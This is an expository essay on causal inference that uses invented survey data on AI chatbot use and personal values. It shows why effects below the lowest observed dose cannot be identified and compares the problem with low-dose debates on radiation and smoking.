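Nobody in the survey has a dose below 2 hours, so every recorded score stays the same. The adjustment is zero at 2 hours, so the new curves are as continuous as the old ones. Everyone's score without AI has fallen by the same 6c points, so if the groups' trends were parallel before, they still are. But the average effect of AI has risen by 6c points, or c points per hour. Because c can be any number, positive or negative, the effect can be too.

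Each row of the following table fits the invented data exactly and satisfies both assumptions. "Without AI" means that only that person had never used it.

| Average score without AI | Change since the first survey without AI | Average effect | Effect per hour, all users | Effect per hour, 2-hour group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | −3 | 7 | 1.17 | 2.5 |
| 50 | +1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 51 | +2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
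| 54 | +5 | −1 | −0.17 | −1.5 |

The ends of a 0–100 scale only limit the average effect to between −47 and +53 points, which is too wide a range to be useful. Assuming continuity doesn't help either, because it rules out a sudden jump at zero but not a climb from 46 to 51 over the first two hours.

The proof also holds under a stronger version of parallel trends. The version that de Chaisemartin and colleagues use for the near-zero method covers only the least-exposed people and the population as a whole. A researcher could assume instead that people at every dose would have changed by the same amount without AI. The adjustment in the proof still satisfies this assumption, because it lowers the score that each person would have had without AI by the same amount. Under parallel trends the groups share a trend, but the researcher still doesn't know what that trend is. Earlier surveys can't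 supply it, because they show how scores changed before people used AI, not how they would have changed since then without it.

To learn more, the researcher needs an assumption about the effects themselves, such as a particular shape for the curve below 2 hours. De Chaisemartin and colleagues considered several alternatives, including a cap on the size of the effect and a limit on how sharply the curve bends. They concluded that every alternative restricts how effects vary.

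### When the least-exposed group reveals the sign

A weaker assumption can settle whether the average effect is positive or negative. Everybody's average change was 4 points and the 2-hour group's was 2. Under parallel trends, the change without AI is the same in both figures, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. What remains is the difference between two effects of AI:

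4 − 2 = 6 × (effect per hour, all users) − 2 × (effect per hour, 2-hour group)

Every row of the table satisfies this equation. The left side is positive, so the average effect must be positive too unless the 2-hour group responds to AI in the same direction as users in general but far more strongly per hour. De Chaisemartin and colleagues show that the difference in changes has the same sign as the average effect if the least-exposed group's response per unit of dose is less than (average dose ÷ lowest dose) times the average response. In the invented data, the limit is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 times the average response.

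The first three rows of the table pass, the first with a ratio of about 2.1. The last row fails. In that row, the first two hours of AI use lower people's scores by 3 points and later hours raise them again, so light users lose 1.5 points per hour, nine times the average loss. A researcher who looked only at users would see scores rise with use and conclude that AI makes people value success more, although on average it made them value it less.

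Something similar may have happened with loneliness in the chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues. Average use in the trial was about 5.3 times the lightest user's. If trends were parallel, the lightest users' response per minute would therefore have to be less than about 5.3 times the average. It could easily be higher if the first minute of each day brings most of the relief.

The limit is looser when the lowest dose is small compared with the average. With a lowest dose of half an hour, the limit would be 12 times, which few plausible curves would exceed. But the condition can't be checked with surveys from before people used AI, because it concerns how people respond to AI.

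### Selection on gains

There are no data below 2 hours. Even between 2 and 10 hours, where there are data, the gradient among users may not show what happens when a person uses AI more. Callaway and colleagues prove that, under ordinary parallel trends, the difference between two dose groups' changes in outcome equals the effect on the heavier users of having the higher dose instead of the lower one, plus the difference between the two groups in how they respond to the lower dose.

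In the invented data, suppose both groups would have averaged 50 without AI. Two hours a week raised the 2-hour group's average by 1 point, and 10 hours raised the 10-hour group's by 5. Suppose also that the 10-hour group is more impressionable and would have gained 3 points from just 2 hours. Going from 2 hours to 10 then added only 2 points to their average. The other 2 points of the 4-point difference between the groups come from the 10-hour group's stronger response to the first two hours. The gradient across the groups is 0.5 points per hour, but the causal slope for the 10-hour group between 2 and 10 hours is 0.25.

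An early draft by Callaway and colleagues contains a more extreme example. Suppose a treatment helps each person up to some best dose and then starts to do harm, and that everybody knows and takes their own best dose. Nobody would gain from a little more, so the causal slope at that dose is zero for every person. Yet people with higher best doses may also benefit more overall, in which case outcomes rise steadily with dose across people.

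The same bias arises whenever people who respond more strongly to AI also use it more, even though they aren't trying to maximise their score on a values questionnaire. For example, someone who takes a chatbot's advice to heart may find it more useful and keep coming back.

Differences in how people respond also affect what a researcher can conclude about zero exposure. Suppose each person's dose-response curve is straight, but some are steeper than others. Each row below again produces averages of exactly 51, 53 and 55.

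| Average score without AI | Points per hour, 2-hour group | Points per hour, 6-hour group | Points per hour, 10-hour group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.6 |

The line through the three averages reaches the right value at zero only in the middle row. So to extrapolate to zero, a researcher who knew that AI affects everybody in proportion to their hours would still need to know that light and heavy users respond equally.

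De Chaisemartin and colleagues recommend testing whether changes lie on a straight line, and the test is informative when there are near-zero users. If continuity holds and trends are parallel at every dose, a straight line implies that the average effect per hour is the same at every dose, and an ordinary regression estimates it correctly. Without near-zero users, a straight line gives at most the average effect per hour beyond the lowest dose, and only if people at every dose respond equally to the first two hours, which cannot be tested.

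Callaway and colleagues call the assumption that removes selection on gains "strong parallel trends". It holds if each dose group changed by as much as all users would have changed, on average, at that dose. *Difference-in-differences with stochastic policy shifts of a continuous treatment* (2025) likewise separates an assumption about trends without treatment from one about trends under each dose. Surveys from before AI use began can provide evidence only about the first, since nobody had yet received a dose. According to Callaway and colleagues, economists commonly state the ordinary assumption but interpret their results as if they had made the strong one. Strong parallel trends would establish that the average user would score 51, 53 and 55 at 2, 6 and 10 hours, but would leave the curve below 2 hours undetermined.

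A researcher who suspects selection on gains can ask how much of it would overturn the conclusion. Yu shows how to do this when doses are continuous. Suppose that, at any given dose, the responses of people who use AI an hour apart would differ by at most 0.25 points. The causal slope then lies within 0.25 of the observed one, so in the invented data it is between 0.25 and 0.75. The example above falls at the bottom of this range, because the heavy users' extra 2 points of response are spread over a difference of 8 hours, or 0.25 points per hour.

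Callaway and colleagues' main application shows how much the slope can differ from the total effect. In 1983 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, stopped subsidising hospitals' labour costs, which gave hospitals a reason to rely more on equipment. The dose was the share of a hospital's patients on Medicare, and about 15% of hospitals had a dose of zero. Compared with those hospitals, the reform raised the ratio of capital to labour by about 18%, roughly 1.5 times the estimate from a standard regression. But the estimated slope was steep only at low doses, and slightly negative at most others. A researcher who had data only on hospitals with many Medicare patients could have concluded that the reform did little. Callaway and colleagues take the negative slopes as a sign that strong parallel trends may fail, or that the usual economic model of hospitals is too simple. The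 estimate of the total effect doesn't depend on strong parallel trends, but it does assume that, without the reform, the zero-dose hospitals, many of which served children or psychiatric patients, would have followed the same trend as the rest.

### One regression, two comparisons

Suppose the researcher now finds some non-users, who make up 10% of the enlarged sample and average 45. The obvious thing to do is to enter them at zero hours and fit a single line through everybody. Its slope is about 0.71 points per hour, which is neither the gradient among users nor the difference between users and non-users. Yu shows that it is a weighted average of the two:

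coefficient = w × (slope among users) + (1 − w) × (gap between users and non-users ÷ users' average dose)

w = variance of users' doses ÷ (variance of users' doses + share of non-users × square of users' average dose)

The slope among users is 0.5 points per hour. Users average 53 points, 8 more than non-users, and 6 hours of use, so the difference between the groups is 1.33 points per hour. The variance of hours among users is 10.7 and the non-user share is 0.1, so w, the weight on the slope among users, is 10.7 ÷ (10.7 + 0.1 × 6²), or about 0.75. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.33, or about 0.71 points per hour.

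The weights depend on the share of non-users in the sample. If half the sample were non-users, with the same average scores in every group, w would fall to 0.37 and the coefficient would rise to 1.02. Two surveys with the same average in every group could therefore report different "effects per hour" because one included a larger share of non-users. The fitted line doesn't describe zero exposure well either. With 10% non-users, it predicts a score of 48.4 at zero hours, although the non-users average 45 and the line fitted to users alone predicts 50.

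In Yu's study of hydraulic fracturing, the dose was a score for how suitable a county's geology was for drilling, and the outcome was employment. Across 35 comparisons, the slope among drilling counties had a weight between 0.019 and 0.117 in the regression coefficient. The coefficient came almost entirely from the difference between counties with and without drilling, even though it looked like the effect of slightly better geology.

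The same study shows that a coding decision can change the estimated long-run employment gap without changing the slope. The data set that Yu reused had recorded zeros for 44 counties that had no geological score. Removing those counties raised the gap from 0.043 to 0.051 log points (roughly 4% to 5%) and left the slope unchanged. Recording skipped usage questions as zero hours in an AI survey would risk the same distortion.

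Yu recommends reporting the slope and the gap separately because parallel trends can hold among users but fail between users and non-users, or the reverse. For example, if all users were becoming more ambitious at the same rate for reasons unrelated to AI, while non-users were not, the gap would be too large but the slope would be unaffected.

### When there is only one survey

Studies of AI and values often have no survey from before people started using AI, but much of the algebra still applies. Callaway and colleagues note that their regression results also apply to a single survey with randomly assigned doses if one sets everybody's earlier outcome to zero, so that the change in score equals the score. The proof that any effect fits the data also carries over, because it alters only scores at doses that nobody has. The test for near-zero users still works because it uses only doses, and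 the formula for the regression coefficient holds arithmetically for any outcome.

The near-zero estimator and the sign condition can also be used with a single survey, but they then need a much stronger assumption. An earlier survey lets the groups start from different levels, as long as their scores would have moved in parallel without AI, whereas a single survey requires that their average scores would have been the same without AI. For the near-zero estimator, this means that people who hardly use AI must care about personal success exactly as much, on average, as everybody else would have without AI. The researcher also can no longer check earlier trends.

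If the groups would have differed even without AI, the gradient contains a third component. Suppose that without AI the 2-hour group would have averaged 50 and the 10-hour group 51. With 2 hours of use a week, they would have averaged 51 and 53, because the 10-hour group responds more strongly. With 10 hours, the 10-hour group averages 55. Only the 4-point difference between 51 and 55 is visible in the survey, but 1 point of it would have existed without AI, 1 point is selection on gains, and 2 points are the effect of the extra eight hours. Adjusting for age, education and occupation can reduce the difference that would have existed without AI, as long as the survey measured the characteristics that matter. But those characteristics include people's earlier values, which a single survey taken now can't measure.

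Randomly assigning people to 2, 6 or 10 hours a week would remove both the pre-existing difference and selection on gains, since each group would have the same mix of people. If the averages were still 51, 53 and 55, the researcher could be confident that going from 2 hours to 10 adds 4 points. The average without AI could still be 46, 50, 51 or 54, because the experiment would have assigned nobody to less than 2 hours.

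## Choosing a curve below the lowest observed dose

Even with random assignment, the researcher has to assume a shape for the curve between zero and 2 hours. Most arguments about small doses of AI are based on one of five shapes.

### Five curves through the same means

Let d be hours of use a week. From 2 hours upwards, all five curves follow the line through the three means, 50 + 0.5d. They differ only below 2 hours.

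| Curve | Average score below 2 hours | Meaning | Score at zero | Effect of 2 hours | Effect of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 + 0.5d | Every hour adds half a point, including the first | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Threshold | 51 | The first 2 hours do nothing | 51 | 0 | 4 |
| Any-use jump | 45 at zero, 50 + 0.5d above it | Starting adds 5 points at once, and each hour adds half a point | 45 | 6 | 10 |
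| Steep early rise | 50 + 0.5d − 4(1 − d/2)² | The first minutes matter most, and the extra effect runs out by 2 hours | 46 | 5 | 9 |
| Non-monotone | 50 + 0.5d + 3(1 − d/2)² | A little AI lowers the score, and more raises it | 53 | −2 | 2 |

In the steep curve, the squared term lowers the score to 4 points below the line at zero. This gap shrinks to nothing at 2 hours, where the curve joins the line smoothly. The average rises from 46 at zero to 48 at half an hour a week. The slope at zero is 4.5 points per hour, nine times the slope among users. If any other number h replaces the 4, the curve still passes through all three means, and the score at zero is 50 − h. Setting h to −3 gives the non-monotone curve (one that changes direction), which falls from 53 at zero to about 50.9 at an hour and forty minutes and then rises.

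Under the non-monotone curve, people at 2 hours have lost 2 points, people at 10 hours have gained 2, and people at 6 hours are where they would have been without AI, so the average effect of AI is zero.

### Shapes built into the software

Researchers can adopt a shape without meaning to. Hours of use are usually lopsided, with many people reporting a few and a handful reporting dozens. A common remedy is to analyse the logarithm of the dose. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers add 1 first, and most statistical packages have a ready-made function for this:

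score = a + b × log(1 + dose)

The constant a is the score at zero. Drawing this curve through the 2-hour and 10-hour groups gives a = 47.6 if the dose is in hours and 39.0 if it is in minutes. The estimated effect of 10 hours a week is therefore 7.4 points using hours and 16.0 points using minutes, even though the data are the same.

| Unit of dose | Fitted score at 6 hours | Score at zero | Effect of 10 hours |
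|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 53.1 | 49.8 | 5.2 |
| Hours | 53.6 | 47.6 | 7.4 |
| Minutes | 53.7 | 39.0 | 16.0 |
| Seconds | 53.7 | 28.9 | 26.1 |

The problem comes from the 1 added to the dose, which means one hour when the dose is in hours and one minute when it is in minutes. A logarithmic curve drops by about the same amount every time the dose halves, until the dose is as small as the number added to it. Between 2 hours and 1 minute the dose halves about seven times, and each halving lowers the curve by roughly 1.7 points.

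The 6-hour group offers little protection against choosing the wrong curve. The curves in hours and minutes differ by only 0.1 points at 6 hours, but by 8.6 points at zero. Both miss the group's mean of 53 by more than half a point, but if individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, the researcher would need about 3,600 people in each group for the smaller miss to be statistically significant.

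Other methods build in their own shapes below the lowest observed dose. A natural spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, continues as a straight line beyond the last data point, which gives 50 here. Random forests and other tree-based methods predict roughly the same score for every dose below the lowest observed one, which amounts to a threshold at 2 hours. A Gaussian process gradually returns to an average that the user sets in advance. If that average is the sample mean of 53, the curve can turn upward below 2 hours and become non-monotone. Sorting people into categories with light users as the reference group sets the effect of light use to zero by construction.

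### Why a better fit is no help

All five curves in the first table pass exactly through the three means, so they score equally on every measure of fit. Holding back the 2-hour group doesn't distinguish them either. A line extended from the other two groups correctly predicts 51 at 2 hours, but all five curves also give 51 there, so the correct prediction doesn't favor any of them.

Some criteria penalise a formula for each extra parameter, so they favour the straight line over a line with a jump. This preference for simpler formulas isn't evidence about people who use AI for twenty minutes a week.

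Averaging the curves doesn't solve the problem either. With equal weights, the average score at zero is 49 and the effect of 10 hours is 6 points. A Bayesian average adjusts each curve's initial weight in proportion to how well the curve fits the data. All five fit equally well, so the weights don't change, however many people answer the survey. The result therefore depends on which curves the researcher chose to include. Leaving out the non-monotone curve, for example, moves the average at zero to 48.

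Toxicologists faced a similar problem when they tested chemicals on animals at high doses to estimate the risk at doses a thousand times lower. Crump, Hoel and colleagues warned in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes and their implications for low dose risk assessment* (1976) that such an estimate is "as arbitrary as the interpolation scheme that produced it". But toxicologists had an advantage over AI researchers because their experiments included a control group at zero dose. A wrong curve would misstate the effect of small doses, but they could still measure the effect of the high dose by comparison with the control group. In a survey of AI users alone, a wrong curve also misstates the effect on the heaviest users, because that effect is calculated from the extrapolated value at zero.

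The shape therefore has to come from reasons to think that influence works in one way rather than another.

### Adding to a process already under way

The best-known argument for a straight line at small doses starts from the fact that people get cancer anyway. Crump and colleagues asked what happens when one more carcinogen speeds up a process that is already running. They wrote the cancer rate at dose d as

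I(d) = I₁ + H(D₀ + βd)

Here I₁ is the rate of cancers that arise in unrelated ways. D₀ is the combined background dose of everything that acts through the same process as the new carcinogen, and β converts the new carcinogen's dose into the same units. The function H turns the total into a cancer rate. When d is small,

I(d) ≈ I₁ + H(D₀) + βH′(D₀) × d

where H′(D₀) is the slope of H at the background level. Someone with no exposure to the new carcinogen is already partway up the curve H, and a short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. The extra risk is therefore proportional to the dose, provided that H is rising at D₀.

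Crump and colleagues also calculated how far the curve stays nearly straight if a cell needs several separate changes to become cancerous. The true rate is at most 18% above the straight-line approximation at a dose that doubles the background rate, and at most 0.4% above it at a dose that raises the background rate by a tenth. The approximation fails when there is little background. If an experimental dose adds a hundred times the background rate, a straight line drawn from that dose to zero can overstate the extra risk at small doses by a factor of more than twenty.

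Influence on values has plenty of background. Parents, employers, advertisements and friends all affect how much people care about success, and a chatbot may be one more voice among them. Suppose a person's score is the average of all the messages they hear about success, weighted by hours. If z is the score that other sources alone would produce, s the score that AI alone would produce, and B the weekly hours of other sources, then

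score = z + (s − z) × d ÷ (B + d)

If background exposure B is 40 hours, the curve through the 2-hour and 10-hour means is nearly straight and reaches 49.8 at zero. If B is 2 hours, as it might be for a subject people rarely discuss, the curve rises steeply at first and the score at zero is 45. The survey's 6-hour group provides some evidence about B. Its observed score is 53, while the curve predicts 53.2 with B at 40 hours and 54 with B at 2 hours.

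If AI adds to existing influences, the curve is "linear at low doses". Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, stress that this means only that the curve has a positive slope at zero. It doesn't justify drawing a straight line from the lowest observation to zero. The steep curve also has a positive slope at zero and is nearly straight over the first few minutes. Additivity therefore excludes the threshold and the any-use jump, and also the non-monotone curve if more influence never lowers the score. The linear and steep curves remain possible, as do many others, so the score at zero exposure could be anywhere below 51.

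Rhomberg and colleagues, who include staff of a consultancy and of Dow Chemical, reject additivity as a general rule for diseases other than cancer, partly because living things correct small disturbances. People's values may also recover from small shifts, since friends argue back and the effect of a conversation fades. But this creates a threshold only if small shifts fade more completely than large ones, for instance because people ignore an occasional suggestion but rethink their priorities after hearing it every day. If a fixed share f of AI's influence fades every week, the influence of steady use settles at weekly hours divided by f, which is still proportional to hours.

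Additivity could also fail if AI affects people in a way that nothing else does. Someone who lets a chatbot make decisions they used to think through alone may have had no comparable influence before. D₀ would then be close to zero, and we couldn't use the background to infer the curve's shape.

An experiment could test the argument by assigning new users to 0, 10, 20 or 40 minutes of chatbot use a week. If the effect of small doses is proportional to the dose, each doubling of the dose should double the effect. Crump and colleagues suggested testing whether a chemical strengthens the effect of a known carcinogen. A similar test for AI could use a human coach in place of the carcinogen. If coaching and chatbot use act through the same process, and that process responds less with repeated use, a few hours of coaching should reduce the effect of later chatbot use about as much as a few hours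 with the chatbot would.

### Personal thresholds that average out

Even if each person has a threshold, the population may not have one. Some people may change after one conversation and others after fifty hours, so the average response across the population can rise smoothly from zero. Crump and colleagues made this argument for cells and for people. The *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, which followed a 2007 workshop on environmental chemicals, extended it to other diseases, citing evidence on exposures such as lead, ozone and second-hand smoke.

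Rhomberg and colleagues answer that varied sensitivity spreads a curve out without making it straight. The average response can rise from the first dose only if some people's thresholds are practically zero. Rhomberg and colleagues also suspect that errors in measuring exposure account for many of the apparently straight lines in human data. Misreported hours of AI use can hide a threshold in much the same way. *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Non-Cancer Responses* (Burke, Dominici and colleagues, 2009) defends the workshop's recommendation that researchers consider how much people differ as well as how a chemical acts.

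For values, a lot depends on what happens when someone crosses their threshold. They might change their mind about a career, for example, and gain 20 points at once. If 2.5% of people have their threshold within each extra hour of weekly use, the average rises by 2.5% of 20, or 0.5 points per hour, which matches the observed slope. If thresholds are just as common below 2 hours, the line continues down to 50 at zero hours. If nobody has a threshold below 1 hour, the curve is flat between 0 and 1 hour, and the score at zero is 50.5.

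Crossing a threshold might instead start a gradual change of half a point for every further hour. If thresholds range evenly from 0 to 2 hours, the average score at d hours, for d below 2, is 50.5 + d²/8. This smooth curve joins the observed line at 2 hours, but its slope at zero is zero because few people have thresholds near zero, and those who do have barely begun to change. In this case, averaging rounds off the bend without producing a straight line, as Rhomberg and colleagues argue. The practical difference is small, because if every threshold lies between 0 and 2 hours, the score at zero must be between 50 and 51.

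Following people week by week as they take up AI would help show which version is more accurate. If people change their minds outright, their scores would show lasting jumps, at doses that vary widely from person to person. The share of people who jump during their first hour would show whether thresholds extend down to zero. Each person would need to answer the questionnaire several times before and after, because scores also fluctuate at random.

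### Repeated messages and first contact

Hearing an argument for the tenth time usually changes people less than hearing it for the first, which favours a curve that rises steeply at low doses. After one short conversation, Rahman and colleagues measured a shift equivalent to 4 to 5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what the straight line predicts for 10 hours every week. But that shift soon faded, so it supports a steep curve for lasting effects only if some of each conversation's effect remains.

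If messages lose force steadily, the curve should also bend above 2 hours, where there are data. If each hour closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to some ceiling, a curve through 46 at zero, 51 at 2 hours and 55 at 10 hours puts the 6-hour group at 54.3, well above the observed 53. The steep curve in the table therefore requires two kinds of influence, one that reaches its full effect within 2 hours a week and another that keeps adding half a point per hour. For example, a chatbot's standard encouragement to pursue one's goals might have its full effect in the first few conversations, while reliance on the chatbot for decisions keeps growing. But it would be a coincidence if the first kind reached its full effect just where the data begin, and a researcher who assumes this should have independent evidence for it.

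Evidence for choosing a curve could come from randomly assigning new users to zero, one, two or four conversations a week and measuring everyone after the same delay. If messages have less effect when repeated, the first weekly conversation should change the outcome more than the second. Participants who have already heard a chatbot's usual advice from friends may be past the steep part of the curve before they start.

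Taken literally, the any-use curve in the table gives the full 5 points to someone who uses AI for one minute a week, so the jump needs a cause that doesn't depend on time spent. Starting to use AI might permanently change a habit. For example, someone who learns that a chatbot will answer at midnight may stop phoning a friend, even in weeks when they hardly use the chatbot. Such a change seems more plausible for habits than for how a person ranks their values, at least in the short run.

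A jump and a steep rise look alike unless the data include very low doses. An experiment could distinguish them by giving one group no access to a chatbot, another 5 minutes a week and a third 30 minutes. With a jump, the 5-minute and 30-minute groups would differ from the no-access group by nearly the same amount. With a steep rise, the 30-minute group would differ from it much more than the 5-minute group would.

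The curve could be non-monotone if people use their first hours of AI differently from later ones. Light users might use AI for translations and paperwork and spend the time saved with their families, while heavy users also ask it for advice on getting ahead. Responses to AI can reverse in this way. For example, Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm models were more appealing than very warm ones. If a change of purpose explains a reversal in the curve, the reversal should disappear among people who use AI for only one thing.

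### The linear no-threshold dispute

For decades, radiation protection has relied on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero, including at doses too low for their effects to be visible. The harm from high doses is not seriously disputed. David Brenner of Columbia University explains in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that researchers studying low doses are looking for a very small increase over a very large background, since about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point.

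Some of the best evidence at low doses comes from INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers who wore radiation badges. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, followed 309,932 of them in France, the UK and the US, of whom 28,089 died of solid cancers, a category that excludes leukaemia and other blood cancers. They fitted the model

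death rate = baseline rate × (1 + β × cumulative dose)

with separate baselines for workers who differed in age, sex, country and several other respects. Over the full range of doses, β was 0.52 per gray, the unit of absorbed radiation. A worker with a cumulative dose of 100 milligrays (mGy), or a tenth of a gray, would therefore have a solid-cancer death rate about 5% above the baseline. Zero means no recorded dose at work, because everybody also receives natural radiation and many people have medical scans.

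Richardson and colleagues then left out the higher doses step by step.

| Doses included | β per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| 0–200 mGy | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| 0–100 mGy | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| 0–50 mGy | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| 0–20 mGy | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

Below 100 mGy the slope is about twice as steep as over the full range, which looks more like a steep early rise than a threshold. But curved models fitted only slightly better than a straight line. The bend also largely disappeared among the 84% of workers not flagged for possible internal contamination, so it may reflect the other workers' circumstances more than how radiation acts. Below 20 mGy, the interval includes a protective effect, no effect, and an effect nearly eight times the overall estimate. Exposed workers received 21 mGy on average, so the slope is least certain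 near the doses many of them received.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to detect the effect of a dose as low as 10 mGy. At a slope of 0.52 per gray, 10 mGy raises solid-cancer deaths by about 0.5%. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the dose would raise that share to about 20.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 2.3 million people with the dose, and as many without it, until they died.

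Richardson and colleagues conclude that their results support a straight line with a steeper slope than regulators' current estimates. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, in *INWORKS*, describes the findings as comparable to those from Japanese atomic bomb survivors, the main source of the regulators' estimates. Devanney, in the advocacy blog *Reconsidering LNT*, calls INWORKS deeply flawed and the linear model biological nonsense, arguing that cells repair damaged DNA, so the total dose matters less than how quickly it arrives. Similarly, ten hours of AI exposure in one weekend may not have the same effect as ten hours over a year.

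The repair argument is reasonable, but INWORKS gives it little support. The workers received their doses slowly, yet their estimated risk per unit of dose was no lower than that of the bomb survivors, who received theirs all at once. It was 0.52 for the workers and 0.32 for male survivors aged 20 to 60 when the bombs fell, though both figures are uncertain enough that the true values could be equal. Workers at the Soviet Mayak plutonium plant are an exception, with an estimated risk per gray three to four times lower than in INWORKS, but their early doses are very uncertain.

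The NRC's current rules date from 1991, when it adopted the linear model as a matter of policy because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. In 2021 it rejected three petitions to abandon the model. A central argument in the petitions was that low doses are good for people, which would make the curve non-monotone. In May 2025 an executive order told the agency to reconsider the model. The order criticised it as lacking "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics.

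In its proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC keeps the linear model. It concedes that the margins of error at low doses include zero effect, but it finds no agreed alternative ready for use. It also declines to base limits on a threshold, citing an analysis that put any threshold at 1 rem or less, a fifth of a worker's annual limit. On DNA repair, it quotes an earlier staff paper that found no reason to think that cells' defences treat radiation-induced tumours differently from other tumours. This is close to the additivity argument, since it treats radiation as adding to a process already under way.

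The NRC does propose to drop a policy that rests on the model. Under the model every dose carries some risk, so every reduction helps, and the agency has therefore long required companies to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared this in an interview to having a speed limit and also a rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, Texas Public Radio reports. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that companies would lose their incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. The Department of Energy had already dropped the same standard in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A September timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 17 February 2027 for the NRC's final rule.

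Regulators can justify a straight line for radiation as a deliberately cautious assumption, which is how the International Commission on Radiological Protection described it in 1977, meaning that the true risk at low doses might well be lower. Researchers studying AI and values can't justify it this way. A straight line gives 5 points for 10 hours of use, compared with 4 for a threshold and 10 for an any-use jump, and whether it is worse to overstate or understate AI's influence depends on why someone is asking. Radiation researchers can also compare exposed workers with colleagues who received almost no dose, and study damage to cells in a laboratory. A straight line to zero therefore has better support in their field, where people still dispute it, than in a survey of AI users.

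## Checking the extrapolation against people with zero exposure

If a survey includes people who have never used AI, the researcher can use them to test the curve. In this hold-out check, the researcher fits the curve to users alone and compares its value at zero with the non-users' actual average. The researcher should choose the curve's shape before looking at the non-users' data. The five shapes in the previous section give values at zero from 45 to 53, so someone who already knows the non-users' average can easily find a shape that matches it.

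Suppose the non-users in the invented survey average 45, as in the regression example earlier. The straight line predicts 50, so it misses by 5 points. The miss has two parts:

non-users' score − prediction = (non-users' score − users' score without AI) + (users' score without AI − prediction)

The first bracket is the difference between people who abstain and those who don't, and the second is the error of the curve. The check gives only the sum of the two.

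| Users' average had they never used AI | Difference between the people | Error of the curve | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 46 | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| 45 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

In the top row, the line is right and the non-users are a poor guide to what users would be like without AI. In the bottom row, the reverse is true. The line can also be wrong about users even when it predicts the non-users correctly. If the non-users had averaged 50, the line would have matched their average, but users might still have averaged 46 without AI, with non-users 4 points higher for unrelated reasons.

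The prediction can also miss by chance. With 1,000 people in each group of users, 300 non-users and a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between prediction and result has a standard error of about 1 point. A miss of 5 points is then clearly real, but a miss of less than 2 could easily be chance.

### Cigarettes and heart disease

Smoking is a good test case because researchers have followed many people who never smoked. Hackshaw, Morris and colleagues (2018), in *Low cigarette consumption and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke*, combined 141 cohort studies, which record people's habits and later illnesses. They report relative risks, meaning a smoker's risk divided by that of someone who never smoked, so the value at zero cigarettes is 1 by definition. For coronary heart disease in men, the relative risk is 1.48 at one cigarette a day, 1.58 at five and 2.04 at twenty.

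Now suppose we had data only on the men who smoke 5 or 20 cigarettes a day. Their relative risk rises by 0.46 over those 15 cigarettes, or about 0.031 per cigarette. Extending the line down from 5 a day gives 1.58 − 5 × 0.031, or about 1.43, at zero. We would conclude that smoking 20 a day adds 0.61 to the relative risk, which is only 59% of the 1.04 it really adds.

It does better for the other outcomes, but it never reaches 1.

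| Outcome | 1 a day | 5 a day | 20 a day | Line's prediction at zero | Share of excess risk at 20 a day recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, men | 1.48 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 1.43 | 59% |
| Heart disease, women | 1.57 | 1.76 | 2.84 | 1.40 | 78% |
| Stroke, men | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.64 | 1.19 | 71% |
| Stroke, women | 1.31 | 1.44 | 2.16 | 1.20 | 83% |

Data on men who smoke one cigarette a day would not have shown that the line is wrong at zero. The line predicts a relative risk of 1.46 for them, and the figure is 1.48. The two agree partly because Hackshaw and colleagues estimated the risks at 1, 5 and 20 a day by fitting a smooth curve to the smoking categories in each study. They left never smokers out of those fits so that the value of 1 at zero wouldn't pull the curve down. Where studies reported directly on people who smoked one to seven a day, the observed risks were close to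 the modelled ones.

The miss could come from the curve or from differences between smokers and never smokers. Never smokers could be healthier in other ways, in which case a smoker who had never started would still have had a relative risk above 1.

Lung cancer can help test whether misreported smoking explains the bend in the heart disease curve, but it is a weak test of whether never smokers are healthier in general. In one study of 42,722 people, the relative risk of lung cancer was 2.79 for those who smoked one to four cigarettes a day and 31.69 for those who smoked 20 to 24. A straight line through these risks, plotted at the midpoints of the two ranges, reaches −0.9 at zero. A negative risk is impossible, but on a scale that runs to 32, −0.9 is close to the never smokers' risk of 1, and the line recovers 106% of the excess. For heart disease among men in the same study, the line recovers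 only 41%. If the bend in the heart disease curve came from heavy smokers who claimed to be light ones, the lung cancer curve would bend too. But a 40% difference in background risk between smokers and never smokers would account for the whole miss in men's heart disease, and it would be too small to notice next to a thirtyfold risk of lung cancer.

Better evidence comes from smokers who changed their habits. Hackshaw and colleagues describe three large studies that followed heavy smokers. Those who cut down substantially without quitting had 1.06, 1.02 and 0.92 times the risk of heart or circulatory disease of those who carried on as before, so cutting down did little or nothing. Those who quit had 0.67, 0.46 and 0.43 times the risk. All of these people had been heavy smokers, so differences between smokers and never smokers can't explain the contrast, although people who manage to quit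 may also be unusual. Cutting down did reduce the risk of lung cancer, as a roughly linear dose-response curve would predict.

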